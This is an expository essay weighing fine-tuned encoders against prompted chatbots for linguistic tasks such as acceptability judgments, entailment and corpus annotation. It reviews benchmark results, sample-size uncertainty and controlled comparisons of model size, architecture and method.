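A fine-tuned encoder needs labelled sentences, and most people with a question about language have none. The case for prompted chatbots is that they can now work without labelled sentences. The strongest version of this case is that large models match fine-tuned encoders with few or no labels, and do better on sentences unlike those in the encoder's training set. A chatbot can also apply a new category as soon as a linguist describes it.

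If this is right, encoders keep their advantages in price and repeatability, but these matter mainly for large jobs that will be run many times. The evidence is good for English and for categories that a page of instructions can explain, but more mixed for acceptability judgments in other languages.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

GPT-3's result on SuperGLUE was the first sign that a prompt might replace a training set. Brown and colleagues put 32 labelled examples of each task in the prompt, and GPT-3 averaged 71.8 without being trained on the tasks. The larger BERT, the standard encoder, averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on the full training sets. However, the best fine-tuned system of the time averaged 89.0, and GPT-3 did poorly on some tasks, including WiC, where it did no better than guessing.

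SuperGLUE has no acceptability task. Its designers left out CoLA because fine-tuned systems had already passed the estimate of human performance, and most developers of large models then stopped reporting CoLA scores. *Revisiting Acceptability Judgements* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and four sizes of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The test sentences came from CoLA's in-domain development set and from CoLAC, the paper's own corpus of 7,495 Chinese sentences from linguistics publications. The table gives the MCC of the largest InstructGPT and of ChatGPT.

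| Examples in the prompt | InstructGPT, CoLA | ChatGPT, CoLA | InstructGPT, CoLAC | ChatGPT, CoLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | −3.4 | 0.0 | −2.6 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 54.7 | 2.5 | 42.8 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 64.6 | 2.5 | 47.8 |

The largest InstructGPT scored zero on CoLA, probably because it gave every sentence the same answer. ChatGPT did no better without examples, but one example raised its score by 58 points. A single labelled sentence can't teach English grammar, so ChatGPT must already have had most of the ability it needed, and the example may only have clarified the task.

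With five examples, ChatGPT came within about 5 points of the human score of 69.7 on CoLA. It was further behind in Chinese. The combined predictions of five fine-tuned Chinese encoders scored 58.1, and individual native speakers averaged 65.1 when Hu and colleagues compared their judgments with the Chinese corpus's labels.

### ChatGPT on GLUE

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Understand Too?*, compared the January 2023 version of ChatGPT with four encoders on eight GLUE tasks. They fine-tuned each encoder on each task's full training set. They first gave ChatGPT only a question, such as whether a sentence was grammatically correct, then added five labelled examples to the prompt, and finally used five examples with the reasoning written out before each answer, a form of chain-of-thought prompting.

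| Task | BERT, smaller | RoBERTa, larger | ChatGPT, no examples | ChatGPT, five examples | ChatGPT, five worked-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (MCC) | 56.4 | 65.3 | 56.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 |
| MRPC (accuracy) | 90.0 | 92.0 | 66.0 | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| QQP (accuracy) | 80.0 | 90.0 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 86.0 |
| MNLI, in-domain (accuracy) | 82.7 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 82.7 | 85.3 |
| MNLI, out-of-domain (accuracy) | 82.7 | 90.7 | 81.3 | 84.0 | 86.7 |
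| RTE (accuracy) | 70.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 79.2 | 87.8 | 78.7 | 83.8 | 86.2 |

On average, ChatGPT equalled the smaller BERT when given no examples and came close to the larger RoBERTa when given five worked examples. But these scores come from very small samples. Zhong and colleagues had to limit the number of questions they put to ChatGPT, so they drew 25 items per label from each development set. Most tasks therefore had 50 items, and MNLI had 75.

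The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* items is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 84% on 50 items, that is about 5 points. The difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 7, so a gap has to reach roughly 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. (Every system judged the same items, which probably makes the true error somewhat smaller.)

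CoLA shows how little some of the differences amount to. When a test has 25 acceptable and 25 unacceptable sentences, the formula for the MCC simplifies to

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{c-25}{\sqrt{k(50-k)}}$$

where *c* is the number of correct answers and *k* is the number of sentences the judge accepts. Only one value of *c* fits each of ChatGPT's scores. It got 39 sentences right with no examples, 40 with five and 42 with five worked-out ones. The smaller BERT also got 39 right, and the larger RoBERTa got 41. ChatGPT's best score on CoLA therefore beats RoBERTa's by a single sentence.

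The worked-out examples were also partly wrong. One gives the lack of a verb as the reason "Surprised me that you came early" is unacceptable, but the sentence actually lacks the subject "it". ChatGPT had drafted these explanations and the researchers had edited them. This one seems unlikely to have taught ChatGPT any grammar, and an improvement of three sentences out of 50 doesn't show that it did.

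Four of the differences are too large to dismiss in this way:

- On MRPC, ChatGPT with no examples was 24 points behind the smaller BERT, which is about three standard errors.
- On MRPC's non-paraphrases alone, ChatGPT got 11 of 25 right and the smaller BERT got 23.
- On RTE, ChatGPT was 18 points ahead of the smaller BERT, though not clearly ahead of the larger RoBERTa.
- On the eight-task average, the larger RoBERTa was 9 points ahead of ChatGPT with no examples. The standard error of this difference is about 3 points, because the average draws on several hundred items.

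Zhong and colleagues also concluded that ChatGPT beat all the encoders on entailment by a large margin, but their MNLI results don't support this. On in-domain MNLI, ChatGPT beat the larger RoBERTa by only one pair out of 75, and on out-of-domain MNLI it came last of the five systems. The RTE result is more reliable, because they repeated ChatGPT's part of that test on the whole development set of 277 pairs. It scored 83.8% with no examples and 89.9% with five worked examples, with a standard error of only about 2 points. The larger BERT scored 70.1% on RTE's separate test set in 2018, so ChatGPT was probably well ahead of BERT on this kind of entailment, without any training on it.

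ChatGPT failed on MRPC mostly because it accepted too many pairs as paraphrases. It recognised 22 of the 25 true paraphrases, but it also accepted pairs in which both sentences reported a rise in some value and gave different figures. An encoder learns from thousands of labelled pairs how much difference MRPC's annotators would tolerate, whereas ChatGPT had to guess this from a prompt about whether two sentences "have the same semantics". Worked-out examples raised its score to 82%, which is still 10 points below the larger RoBERTa, though the difference could be due to chance.

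### Acceptability in four languages

In 2024, judging acceptability still looked like a weak point for chatbots. *Encoder vs Decoder* (2024) compared encoders and decoders in several Germanic languages and found that encoders could do significantly better at understanding tasks than decoders many times their size. The decoders, which generate text, tended to be good at answering questions but poor at judging acceptability.

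In *Unveiling the Linguistic Acceptability Judgments of Large Language Models in Multilingual Contexts*, Xing, Huang and colleagues (2025) found less clear-cut results. They tested eight large models, with no examples in the prompt, on CoLA, CoLAC, JCoLA (Japanese) and RuCoLA (Russian), and compared them with the best published encoder for each language. The table shows the MCC of the encoders and six of the models.

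| Test sentences | Fine-tuned encoder | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | DeepSeek-R1-32B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, in-domain | 72.5 | 66.6 | 71.1 | 73.8 | 71.6 | 63.3 | 65.0 |
| English, out-of-domain | 56.5 | 68.2 | 65.4 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 63.0 |
| Chinese | – | 62.2 | 71.1 | 63.6 | 53.7 | 51.7 | 50.7 |
| Japanese, in-domain | 46.6 | 40.5 | 40.0 | 36.4 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 29.3 |
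| Japanese, out-of-domain | 50.6 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 60.0 | 51.1 | 46.9 | 48.4 |
| Russian, in-domain | 59.4 | 44.4 | 41.2 | 26.9 | 34.2 | 32.9 | 30.3 |
| Russian, out-of-domain | 55.8 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 47.5 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 49.2 |

The English encoder, from *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2022), is a BERT model whose classifier uses extra features describing the pattern of connections BERT makes between the words of a sentence. It scored 72.5 on sentences from the publications it had trained on and 56.5 on sentences from other publications. GPT-4o scored 66.6 and 68.2. It was given no examples from either set, so there was no reason to expect a lower score on the second.

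Each half has a little over 500 sentences, which gives each score a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The encoder's 6-point lead in-domain could therefore be chance, but GPT-4o's lead of nearly 12 points out-of-domain probably isn't. All eight models beat the encoder out-of-domain, the weakest by 6.5 points. This is the best evidence that chatbots perform better on unfamiliar material, which matters in practice because a linguist's new sentences rarely come from the textbooks that supplied the labels. Part of the advantage may come from model size, however, since a fine-tuned decoder with 7 billion weights scored only 7 points lower out-of-domain than in-domain.

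The Japanese results follow the same pattern with a bigger contrast. The encoder beat GPT-4o by 6 points on sentences from textbooks and handbooks, the kind it was fine-tuned on, but GPT-4o beat the encoder by 15 points on sentences from journal articles. The encoder fell behind even though its own score was slightly higher on the journal sentences. GPT-4o scored more than 25 points higher on them than on the textbook and handbook sentences, which suggests that the journal sentences were easier to judge.

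In Russian, the encoder beat GPT-4o by 15 points in-domain. Only DeepSeek-V3 beat the encoder out-of-domain, by less than 5 points, even though the encoder had trained on linguists' examples. RuCoLA's out-of-domain sentences come from translation and paraphrasing programs, so they contain different mistakes from the ones linguists invent.

Xing and colleagues had no encoder results in Chinese for comparison, but the combined encoders in Hu and colleagues' study had scored 58.1 on the same 492 development sentences. GPT-4o scored 4 points higher than that, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 13 points higher. Two years earlier, ChatGPT had scored 47.8 with five examples, so chatbots went from well behind the encoders to ahead of them on Chinese.

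Reasoning before answering did not help. QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1-32B are both versions of Qwen2.5-32B that their developers trained to reason at length, so the original model is a natural comparison. Across the seven rows of the table, the two reasoning models did worse than the original in 12 of 14 comparisons. Xing and colleagues give the example of "Mary listens to the Grateful Dead, she gets depressed", which CoLA counts as acceptable because it can mean that whenever Mary listens to the band, she gets depressed. One reasoning model's output included the observation that people write such sentences informally, but the model then applied the rule against joining two clauses with a comma and classified the sentence as unacceptable. In this case the extra reasoning gave the model more opportunity to apply a school grammar rule, although CoLA's compilers had deliberately kept violations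 of such rules out of the corpus.

These models are all from 2024 and early 2025. Their results show that by then a chatbot given no labels could match a good encoder on English acceptability. In 2023, a chatbot could do so only when the prompt happened to suit the model.

### Smaller languages and harder sentences

Fine-tuned encoders need labeled data, which nobody has compiled for most of the world's languages. *QFrBLiMP* (2025) lists acceptability corpora for 12 languages, nearly all of them European. Training on English labels transfers poorly to other languages. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on English sentences and tested it on Russian ones, it scored 18.7 in-domain, compared with 46.3 after training on Russian labels. On Chinese, it scored 46.0, compared with 62.6 after training on Chinese labels.

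A chatbot needs no labels in a new language, but it must have learned the language. Plum, Körner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ltzGLUE* using Luxembourgish, which has about 400,000 speakers. They fine-tuned six encoders on eight tasks and gave the same tasks to four large chatbots with no examples. Scores are F1 for the encoders and macro-F1 for the chatbots.

| Task | Best encoder | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B |
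|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable or not | 90.0 | 75.2 | 67.8 |
| Which kind of error, if any | 88.8 | 51.5 | 39.7 |
| Entailment | 52.8 | 88.5 | 84.2 |

The encoders easily outperformed the chatbots on both acceptability tasks but did much worse on entailment, where they scored barely above chance. This difference is partly due to the amount of training data, since the encoders were trained on about 14,700 sentences for acceptability and only 1,876 pairs for entailment. GPT-5-mini had an unfair advantage on entailment because Plum and colleagues had used it to check the labels, but Qwen3-235B was not used to check them and did nearly as well.

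The acceptability test also favoured the encoders, because an encoder that trains on thousands of its unacceptable sentences can learn to spot how they were made. Plum and colleagues produced them with a program that altered dictionary examples by changing a verb form or an adjective ending, deleting two or three words, or replacing a word with its least common spelling. Luxembourgish spelling is still being standardised, and a chatbot cannot infer that rare spellings count as errors in this test. The 15-point gap therefore probably overstates how much better the encoders are at Luxembourgish grammar, though it fairly measures how much training helps on this test.

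Newer and stronger models also have trouble with sentences that experts write to fool them. For *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), professional linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages to test difficult points of grammar. One Finnish example uses "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand", with the ending that many similar words take, but the correct form is "Thaimaahan". The final test has 100 sentences per language, half of them with an error, and the prompt asks the model to answer in one word whether a sentence contains an error. The best of more than 50 models reached an MCC of 36. Most of the others were near chance, and they mainly erred by accepting bad sentences.

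Chatbots might do better on ordinary sentences than this low score suggests, because the test sentences were selected for difficulty. Burkert and colleagues considered a sentence only if at least two of five mid-range models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, got it wrong, and then kept the hardest of these. To check whether this was unfair to particular developers' models, they rescored all the models on sentences chosen without each developer's model in turn. Meta's models gained 11 points, while Google's and OpenAI's hardly changed, so the choice of the five models used for selection doesn't explain the best models' low scores.

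M-GATE also tests something slightly different from CoLA, because its errors had to be indisputable according to a language's official or standard authorities. Some of the English items concern the subjunctive in sentences like "it is important that he go", where many native speakers would accept "goes". Reasoning again made little difference to these judgments and lowered some models' scores, although it reliably improved the same models' translations. Burkert and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned encoder, so their results show that chatbots have weaknesses in grammar but not whether an encoder would avoid them.

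### Prompts with thousands of examples

A fine-tuned encoder can learn from every available label, while GPT-3's prompt had room for at most 100 examples. This used to be a strong argument for fine-tuning, but it has weakened because newer models accept much longer prompts. CoLA's sentences average 34 characters, so its whole training set, with labels, comes to roughly 120,000 tokens. That is nearly 60 times GPT-3's limit, but it fits in the prompts of many current chatbots.

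Prompted models can also benefit from large numbers of examples. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 whose prompt could hold up to 80,000 tokens. Performance kept rising past 2,000 examples, and it approached and sometimes exceeded that of models fine-tuned on thousands of examples from the same datasets. One dataset had 50 types of question, too many for a short prompt to comfortably include an example of each. The order of the examples still mattered, and grouping them by label strongly affected the results.

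*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found that long prompts also reduce the work of choosing examples. Earlier researchers had developed ways to pick the most helpful examples for each test item. Across 18 datasets with much longer prompts, the main problem became finding enough examples to fill the prompt. When there were too few, generating more from the existing ones improved performance by 5%.

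These gains depend on the task, however. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) separates tasks where a model can do well by copying the labels of the few examples most like the test item from tasks where it has to combine information from all the examples. The best of 12 models did well on the first group with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, but many models got significantly worse on the second group at only 16,000 tokens.

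Acceptability judgment probably involves some of both. If the prompt contains "John must take any of the cards", a model may detect the same misuse of "any" in a new sentence. But many new sentences will break rules that no example in the prompt closely illustrates, and for those a longer prompt may help less than the first group's results suggest.

A direct comparison from corpus linguistics favours long prompts. Tichý and colleagues had chatbots tag words in eighteenth-century letters for part of speech, using a scheme with well over 100 tags. One long prompt contained the scheme's complete guidelines, and another contained the training portion of the annotated letters. Accuracy was about the same with both, but macro-F1 was around 10% higher with the annotated letters, so the examples mainly helped with rare tags.

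The remaining objection is cost. A 120,000-token prompt costs 30 cents at GPT-4o's January 2026 price, so a million judgments would cost $300,000. Providers often charge less for text repeated across requests, but even with a 90% discount the job would cost $30,000, compared with $8 for BERT. Long prompts let a chatbot use as many labels as an encoder, but they only make sense for a fairly small number of sentences.

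### Categories without a training set

Linguists have started to use chatbots to sort the results of corpus searches, a task for which they seldom have training data. A search returns every occurrence of a word, including uses that are irrelevant to the study. For example, a linguist might want to know how the balance between "consider him intelligent", "consider him to be intelligent" and "consider him as intelligent" has changed. In all three, "consider" introduces an evaluation, but a search for the verb also returns sentences like "please consider all options", where it doesn't. One web corpus has 18 million occurrences of the verb, and in a sample of 200 only 11.5% were evaluative.

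Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2025), in *Large corpora and large language models*, taught this distinction to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a chat window. They gave it instructions and about 500 labelled sentences, then corrected its answers on 100 more. It labelled only 67% of the next 100 sentences correctly. After further rounds of correction, it labelled 95 of 102 new sentences correctly, an accuracy of 93% and an MCC of 86. The process took about an hour but used as many labels as an encoder might have needed.

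A year later they no longer needed the labelled training sentences. For *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (Morin and Marttinen Larsson, 2025), they wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-5 that defined the category, gave examples and covered awkward cases. It also told GPT-5 to treat a use as evaluative if "to be" or "as" can go after the object without changing the meaning. GPT-5 sorted all 99,406 occurrences of the verb in a historical corpus of American English, and a second prompt had it sort the 44,527 evaluative ones into the three variants. The two jobs took 59 hours and cost $104, whereas a person spending ten seconds on each line would have needed 400 hours.

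They then checked a random sample from each job, spread across decades and genres. GPT-5 was right on 1,440 of 1,454 lines in the first (99.0%) and 1,416 of 1,428 in the second (99.2%). Class imbalance did not inflate these scores, since 44% of the lines in the first sample were evaluative and the MCC was 98. Most errors were lines that GPT-5 wrongly labelled evaluative, such as "I know people consider all mediums alike". The errors were too few and too scattered to alter the historical trends.

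The results were good enough to show that "consider him as intelligent" gave way to "consider him intelligent" over the nineteenth century, while "consider him to be intelligent" slowly spread in academic prose.

Tichý and colleagues' experiments with 48 models suggest this case was not unusually easy. The table gives the best accuracy on five of their tasks, with a human or automatic comparison where available.

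| Task | Items | Best chatbot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function of "like" in conversation | 115 | about 95% | expert annotators, 98% |
| Type of "-ing" clause in news reports | 318 | about 98% | – |
| Correctness of learners' "in", "on" and "at" | 1,284 | 93.6% | – |
| Part of speech in eighteenth-century letters | 5,681 | about 97% | older tagging program, 94.3%; small language models tuned for the task, 92.3% |
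| Dictionary form of Old English words | 2,846 | 98.7% | earlier programs on other texts, about 68% and 72% |

These are the best of many runs, so they slightly overstate how well the chatbots do. The Old English result also used a program that checked each answer against a dictionary and requested another if it found no match, which raised accuracy by about 6.5 points in a typical run. The preposition result is hard to interpret because advanced learners get most prepositions right, so a judge that approved every one would also score well. The letters are the most useful comparison because a prompted chatbot beat models that other researchers had tuned for the same task.

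This does not contradict the lead that trained models have kept on discourse relations and grammar concepts. Those labels depend on many borderline decisions that are hard to write down, whereas the evaluative use of "consider" has a simple test, and a prompt can list most of its exceptions.

Prompting also saves fewer labels than it seems to. Morin and Marttinen Larsson labelled 600 lines to test their prompts and another 2,882 to check the results and measure accuracy to within about one percentage point. A fine-tuned encoder would have needed the same final check. Prompting saved them only the training set, which would have been a small part of the work at the 350 to 500 sentences typical of two-label tasks.

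## The case that most comparisons confuse the method with the model

The third view is that most published comparisons of fine-tuning and prompting can't show which method is better, because they change the model along with the method. For example, prompted GPT-3 beat fine-tuned BERT-Large on SuperGLUE by 71.8 to 69.0, but the two systems had very little in common.

| | Larger BERT | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
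| Weights | 340 million | 175 billion |
| Context for each token | both sides | left side only |
| Pretraining text | 3.3 billion words | about 300 billion tokens |
| Labelled examples per task | the full training set | 32 |
| Method | fine-tuning | in-context learning |

Any of the first four differences could explain the gap, or could hide a larger gap in the other direction. Suppose that GPT-3's size was worth 15 points to it. A GPT-3 of BERT's size would then have trailed BERT by about 12 points, and the same scores would count against prompting. (The 15 is invented. Nobody can read the true figure off this comparison, which is the difficulty.)

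To isolate the effect of the method, a researcher would take one pretrained model and one set of labelled examples, prompt one copy of the model with the examples, fine-tune another copy on them, and test both on the same items. Such experiments are much rarer than comparisons between a chatbot and BERT. Other studies hold the method fixed and vary the architecture or the pretraining data, so researchers can examine the variables more or less one at a time.

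### Size

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023), which responds to the claim that prompted models handle unfamiliar data better than fine-tuned ones. Si and colleagues, for instance, had found GPT-3 more robust than fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, but GPT-3 had 500 times as many weights as the larger RoBERTa. Mosbach and colleagues accept that result for those models but deny that it shows anything about the two methods in general.

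"Unfamiliar data" here means challenge sets, which contain items on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a challenge set for entailment. In MNLI, when every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the first usually entails the second. A model can therefore do well on MNLI by checking for shared words. *SesameBERT* (2019) notes that exceptions in MNLI are probably too rare to stop a model from learning this shortcut.

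In HANS, the second sentence of each pair uses only words from the first, and in half of the pairs the first does not entail the second. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". HANS also targets two narrower shortcuts. One is to assume that a sentence entails any unbroken run of its words, as if "The doctor near the actor danced" entailed "The actor danced". The other is to assume that it entails any complete phrase or clause within it, as if "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entailed "The artist slept". A model that relies on shared words answers "entailment" every time and scores 50%. BERT did well on MNLI but very badly on HANS.

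*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is a similar test for paraphrase. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but describe different flights. The dataset has 108,463 pairs with high word overlap, made by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back, then judged by people. The best models of the time scored below 40% after training on existing paraphrase collections. Adding PAWS pairs to the training data raised their accuracy to 85% without hurting their performance on the older tests. Fine-tuning could evidently teach the distinction once the training data included such pairs, so the shortcut came at least partly from the data.

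Mosbach and colleagues used seven OPT models, which are openly available decoders modelled on GPT-3, with 125 million to 30 billion weights and the same pretraining text. For each method, they drew 16 labelled examples from MNLI, RTE or QQP, split equally between the labels, and repeated this with ten different draws. Sixteen was close to the limit, because 32 examples from RTE would not fit in OPT's 2,048-token prompt. They removed MNLI's "neutral" pairs to leave two labels. They then tested the MNLI and RTE models on the word-overlap part of HANS, and the QQP models on the part of PAWS that comes from QQP.

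Both methods also gave their answers in the same way. The fine-tuned models had no new classification layer and, like the prompted ones, answered with whichever of "Yes" and "No" was more probable. Fine-tuning went through the 16 examples 40 times.

Model size strongly affected both methods. The smallest fine-tuned models stayed near 50% on HANS, as earlier work would predict, and the larger ones did better. The prompted models also mostly stayed near 50%, except for the largest. With MNLI examples in its prompt, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on HANS, and only four of its ten runs did well.

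The RTE results show how ignoring model size can mislead. The prompted 30-billion-weight model beat the fine-tuned 350-million-weight model on HANS by 9 points. This is the usual kind of comparison, and it makes prompting look more robust. But when both methods used the 6.7-billion-weight model, fine-tuning won by 12 points. The fine-tuned 6.7-billion-weight model also beat the prompted 30-billion-weight model by 2 points.

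### Choosing a checkpoint

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model throughout training, so the researcher has to choose which saved version, or checkpoint, to use. Mosbach and colleagues tried both the checkpoint with the best in-domain score and the one with the best score on HANS itself. The table gives fine-tuning's lead over prompting on HANS, in percentage points, for models of equal size. A negative number means prompting was ahead.

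| Weights | RTE examples, checkpoint picked in-domain | RTE examples, checkpoint picked on HANS | MNLI examples, checkpoint picked in-domain | MNLI examples, checkpoint picked on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

For the largest model, the result depends on how the checkpoint is chosen. Fine-tuning and prompting are about level when it is chosen on in-domain data, but fine-tuning is 6 to 10 points ahead when it is chosen on HANS.

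Choosing checkpoints by their HANS scores gives fine-tuning an advantage that most users would not have, because it requires labelled examples of data on which the model is not supposed to have been tested yet. With the 13-billion-parameter model, only 50 HANS items were needed to find the good checkpoints, and scores on those 50 had a correlation of 0.99 with scores on the whole set. But 50 is still three times the number of examples that either method learned from, and a sensible user would probably train on some of them.

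With the checkpoint chosen for its HANS score, the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model scored 10 points higher than the prompted one on HANS but 10 points lower on ordinary MNLI pairs. Even with the checkpoint that did best on MNLI, it was still 6 points behind on those pairs. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning beats prompting both in-domain and out-of-domain at this size. Their detailed comparisons support the weaker claim that fine-tuning is no worse on HANS and can be better.

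The result also held for a second model family and a second way of fine-tuning. With Pythia, also a decoder family, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on HANS by 2 to 8 points at four of five sizes and tied at the fifth, using RTE examples and checkpoints chosen by in-domain performance. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, worked about as well as fine-tuning every weight.

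Increasing the number of fine-tuning examples, up to 128, also improved the larger OPT models on HANS, while the smallest improved only in-domain. The complaint that fine-tuned models learn shortcuts therefore seems to apply mainly to small models.

One reason for caution is that neither method did very well, and a tie between two methods that both fail isn't informative. Even with the most favourable checkpoints, no fine-tuned model averaged more than about 68% on HANS, where answering "entailment" every time scores 50%. Results were worse on QQP, where only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer. The largest prompted model averaged 42% on QQP, when always giving the more common answer would have scored 63%.

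Second, OPT is a weak model to prompt. Si and colleagues had reported 75.3% on HANS for GPT-3 with MNLI examples, almost 19 points above the largest OPT. In the table, fine-tuning's lead disappears at 30 billion parameters when the checkpoint is picked in-domain, because prompting starts to work at that size. Mosbach and colleagues expected their trends to continue in larger models but lacked the resources to test this, and it seems just as plausible that prompting would overtake fine-tuning.

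The study is also weak evidence about BERT, because OPT is a decoder. Mosbach and colleagues chose decoders because they knew of no encoder that could learn well from a prompt. They discuss two earlier studies of fine-tuned encoders on HANS. Utama and colleagues found that the larger RoBERTa relied on shortcuts more as its few-shot training set grew, which Mosbach and colleagues attribute to the model's size. Bandel and colleagues found that encoders can do well on HANS if they are trained for long enough. Neither study compared an encoder with a decoder built in the same way.

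### Architecture

Devlin and colleagues (2018) compared the smaller BERT with the first GPT, matching the models in size but not in training text. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) matched nearly everything. Its Ettin suite pairs encoders with decoders, at sizes from 17 million to 1 billion weights. The two models in each pair have the same number of layers and the same training text and schedule, but differ in reading direction and pretraining task.

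Weller and colleagues then fine-tuned all of them on MNLI. The scores are accuracies.

| Weights | Encoder | Decoder | Encoder's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 1.9 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 3.1 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 3.6 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 3.1 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 1.9 |

The encoder scores higher than the decoder in every pair of models. The encoder with 400 million weights also beats the decoder with 1 billion, by 1.4 points. That gap is unlikely to be chance, because MNLI's in-domain development set has about 9,800 sentence pairs, which gives each score a standard error of roughly 0.3 points. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because Weller and colleagues ran out of computing time and trained both 1-billion-weight models on only a third as much text as the others. This doesn't affect comparisons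 within a pair of models.

Nearly all of the large models available are decoders, so it would be useful to be able to convert them into encoders. Weller and colleagues tried this by training decoders further on filling in hidden words, using 50 billion tokens for most sizes. This did not help on MNLI, where the 400-million-weight decoder went from 88.2 to 87.6. More surprisingly, an encoder of the same size scored 89.4 after 50 billion tokens of next-word training, which was lower than before but still higher than the model that had been a decoder all along. The early training seems to provide something useful for entailment that survives a change of task.

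A study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, from about the same time, found nearly the reverse. In their experiments, starting with next-word training and then switching to hidden words was usually better. But they used only 100 billion tokens, while Ettin used up to 2 trillion. Weller and colleagues suggest that next-word training has an early advantage because the model learns from every token, whereas an encoder learns only from the 15 to 30% that are hidden. That would explain both results, but nobody has tested the whole range of token counts in between.

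So architecture does matter, favouring the encoder by 2 to 4 points on this task when both models are fine-tuned, but size matters much more. Going from 17 million weights to 1 billion added 12 points to the decoders' score, and the largest decoder is ahead of the 150-million-weight encoder. If a chatbot with hundreds of billions of weights matches BERT on entailment, it probably does so in spite of its architecture. Encoders also aren't better on every kind of task. On a set of ten tasks, mostly completing or producing text, the 1-billion-weight decoder averaged 59.0 and the encoder 50.7.

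Ettin provides weaker evidence about grammar than about entailment, because Weller and colleagues did not report CoLA scores for their decoders. The comparison also does not test prompting, since every MNLI model in it was fine-tuned.

### Prompting an encoder

People usually associate prompting with decoders, so most comparisons change the method and the model at the same time. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (Samuel, 2024) separates the two by prompting an encoder without training it further. The encoder is DeBERTa, an improved BERT with 1.5 billion weights.

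Samuel used an encoder's one skill, filling in hidden words, to generate text. The prompt ends with a placeholder for a hidden word, which the model fills in, and repeating this produces text one token at a time, as a decoder does. DeBERTa's training texts always ended with a special marker, so with a single placeholder before that marker, the model tended to finish the sentence at once. Samuel therefore added two more placeholders to leave room for more text and used only the prediction for the first.

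For classification, he had the model compare the possible answers. A decoder scores an answer *w* after a prompt *c* by adding up the log-probability of each token given everything to its left:

$$\sum_i \log P(w_i \mid c, w_{<i})$$

An encoder can also use the tokens to the right. This causes trouble when a long word is split into pieces, because each piece is almost certain once its neighbours are visible. Scored in this way, "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" comes out as far more probable than "super". Samuel therefore hid the token being scored and the two tokens after it:

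$$\sum_i \log P(w_i \mid c, w_{<i}, w_{>i+2})$$

With a few examples in the prompt, DeBERTa averaged 69.6 on SuperGLUE, and a GPT-3 of similar size (1.3 billion weights) averaged 60.0. On RTE, the scores were 62.2 and 50.9. Samuel reused the prompts Brown and colleagues wrote for GPT-3, which if anything put DeBERTa at a disadvantage. With a single example, DeBERTa came within half a point of the full GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many weights. GPT-3 was better at translation and at answering factual questions from memory.

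This is good evidence that in-context learning doesn't require a decoder, but weaker evidence that encoders are better at it, because the pretraining again differs. DeBERTa was trained on 78 gigabytes of fairly clean text, and GPT-3 on at least 570 gigabytes. But DeBERTa's training went over the text many times and took more than three times as much computation as training the GPT-3 model of similar size.

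On WiC, neither model did much better than the 50 expected from guessing. DeBERTa scored 50.8 and GPT-3 scored 53.0. Switching architecture therefore did not improve judgments of word sense, a task the full GPT-3 had already failed.

Samuel's results also include a comparison of the two methods within a single model. DeBERTa fine-tuned on SuperGLUE's training sets averages more than 20 points higher than the same DeBERTa with a prompt. Size, architecture and pretraining are the same in both cases, but the prompts held at most a few dozen labeled examples, while some of the training sets have thousands. The gap therefore reflects both the fine-tuning and the much larger number of labeled examples.

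A decoder usually becomes much easier to prompt after training on instructions, and the same appears to be true of encoders. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, trained ModernBERT, a recent encoder with about 400 million weights, on 20 million examples of tasks with written instructions. In most of these tasks, the model had to fill in a single hidden token, which was the answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, the resulting model scored 43.1 with no examples in the prompt. Two decoders of similar size scored 35.8 and 33.7, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights scored 45.8.

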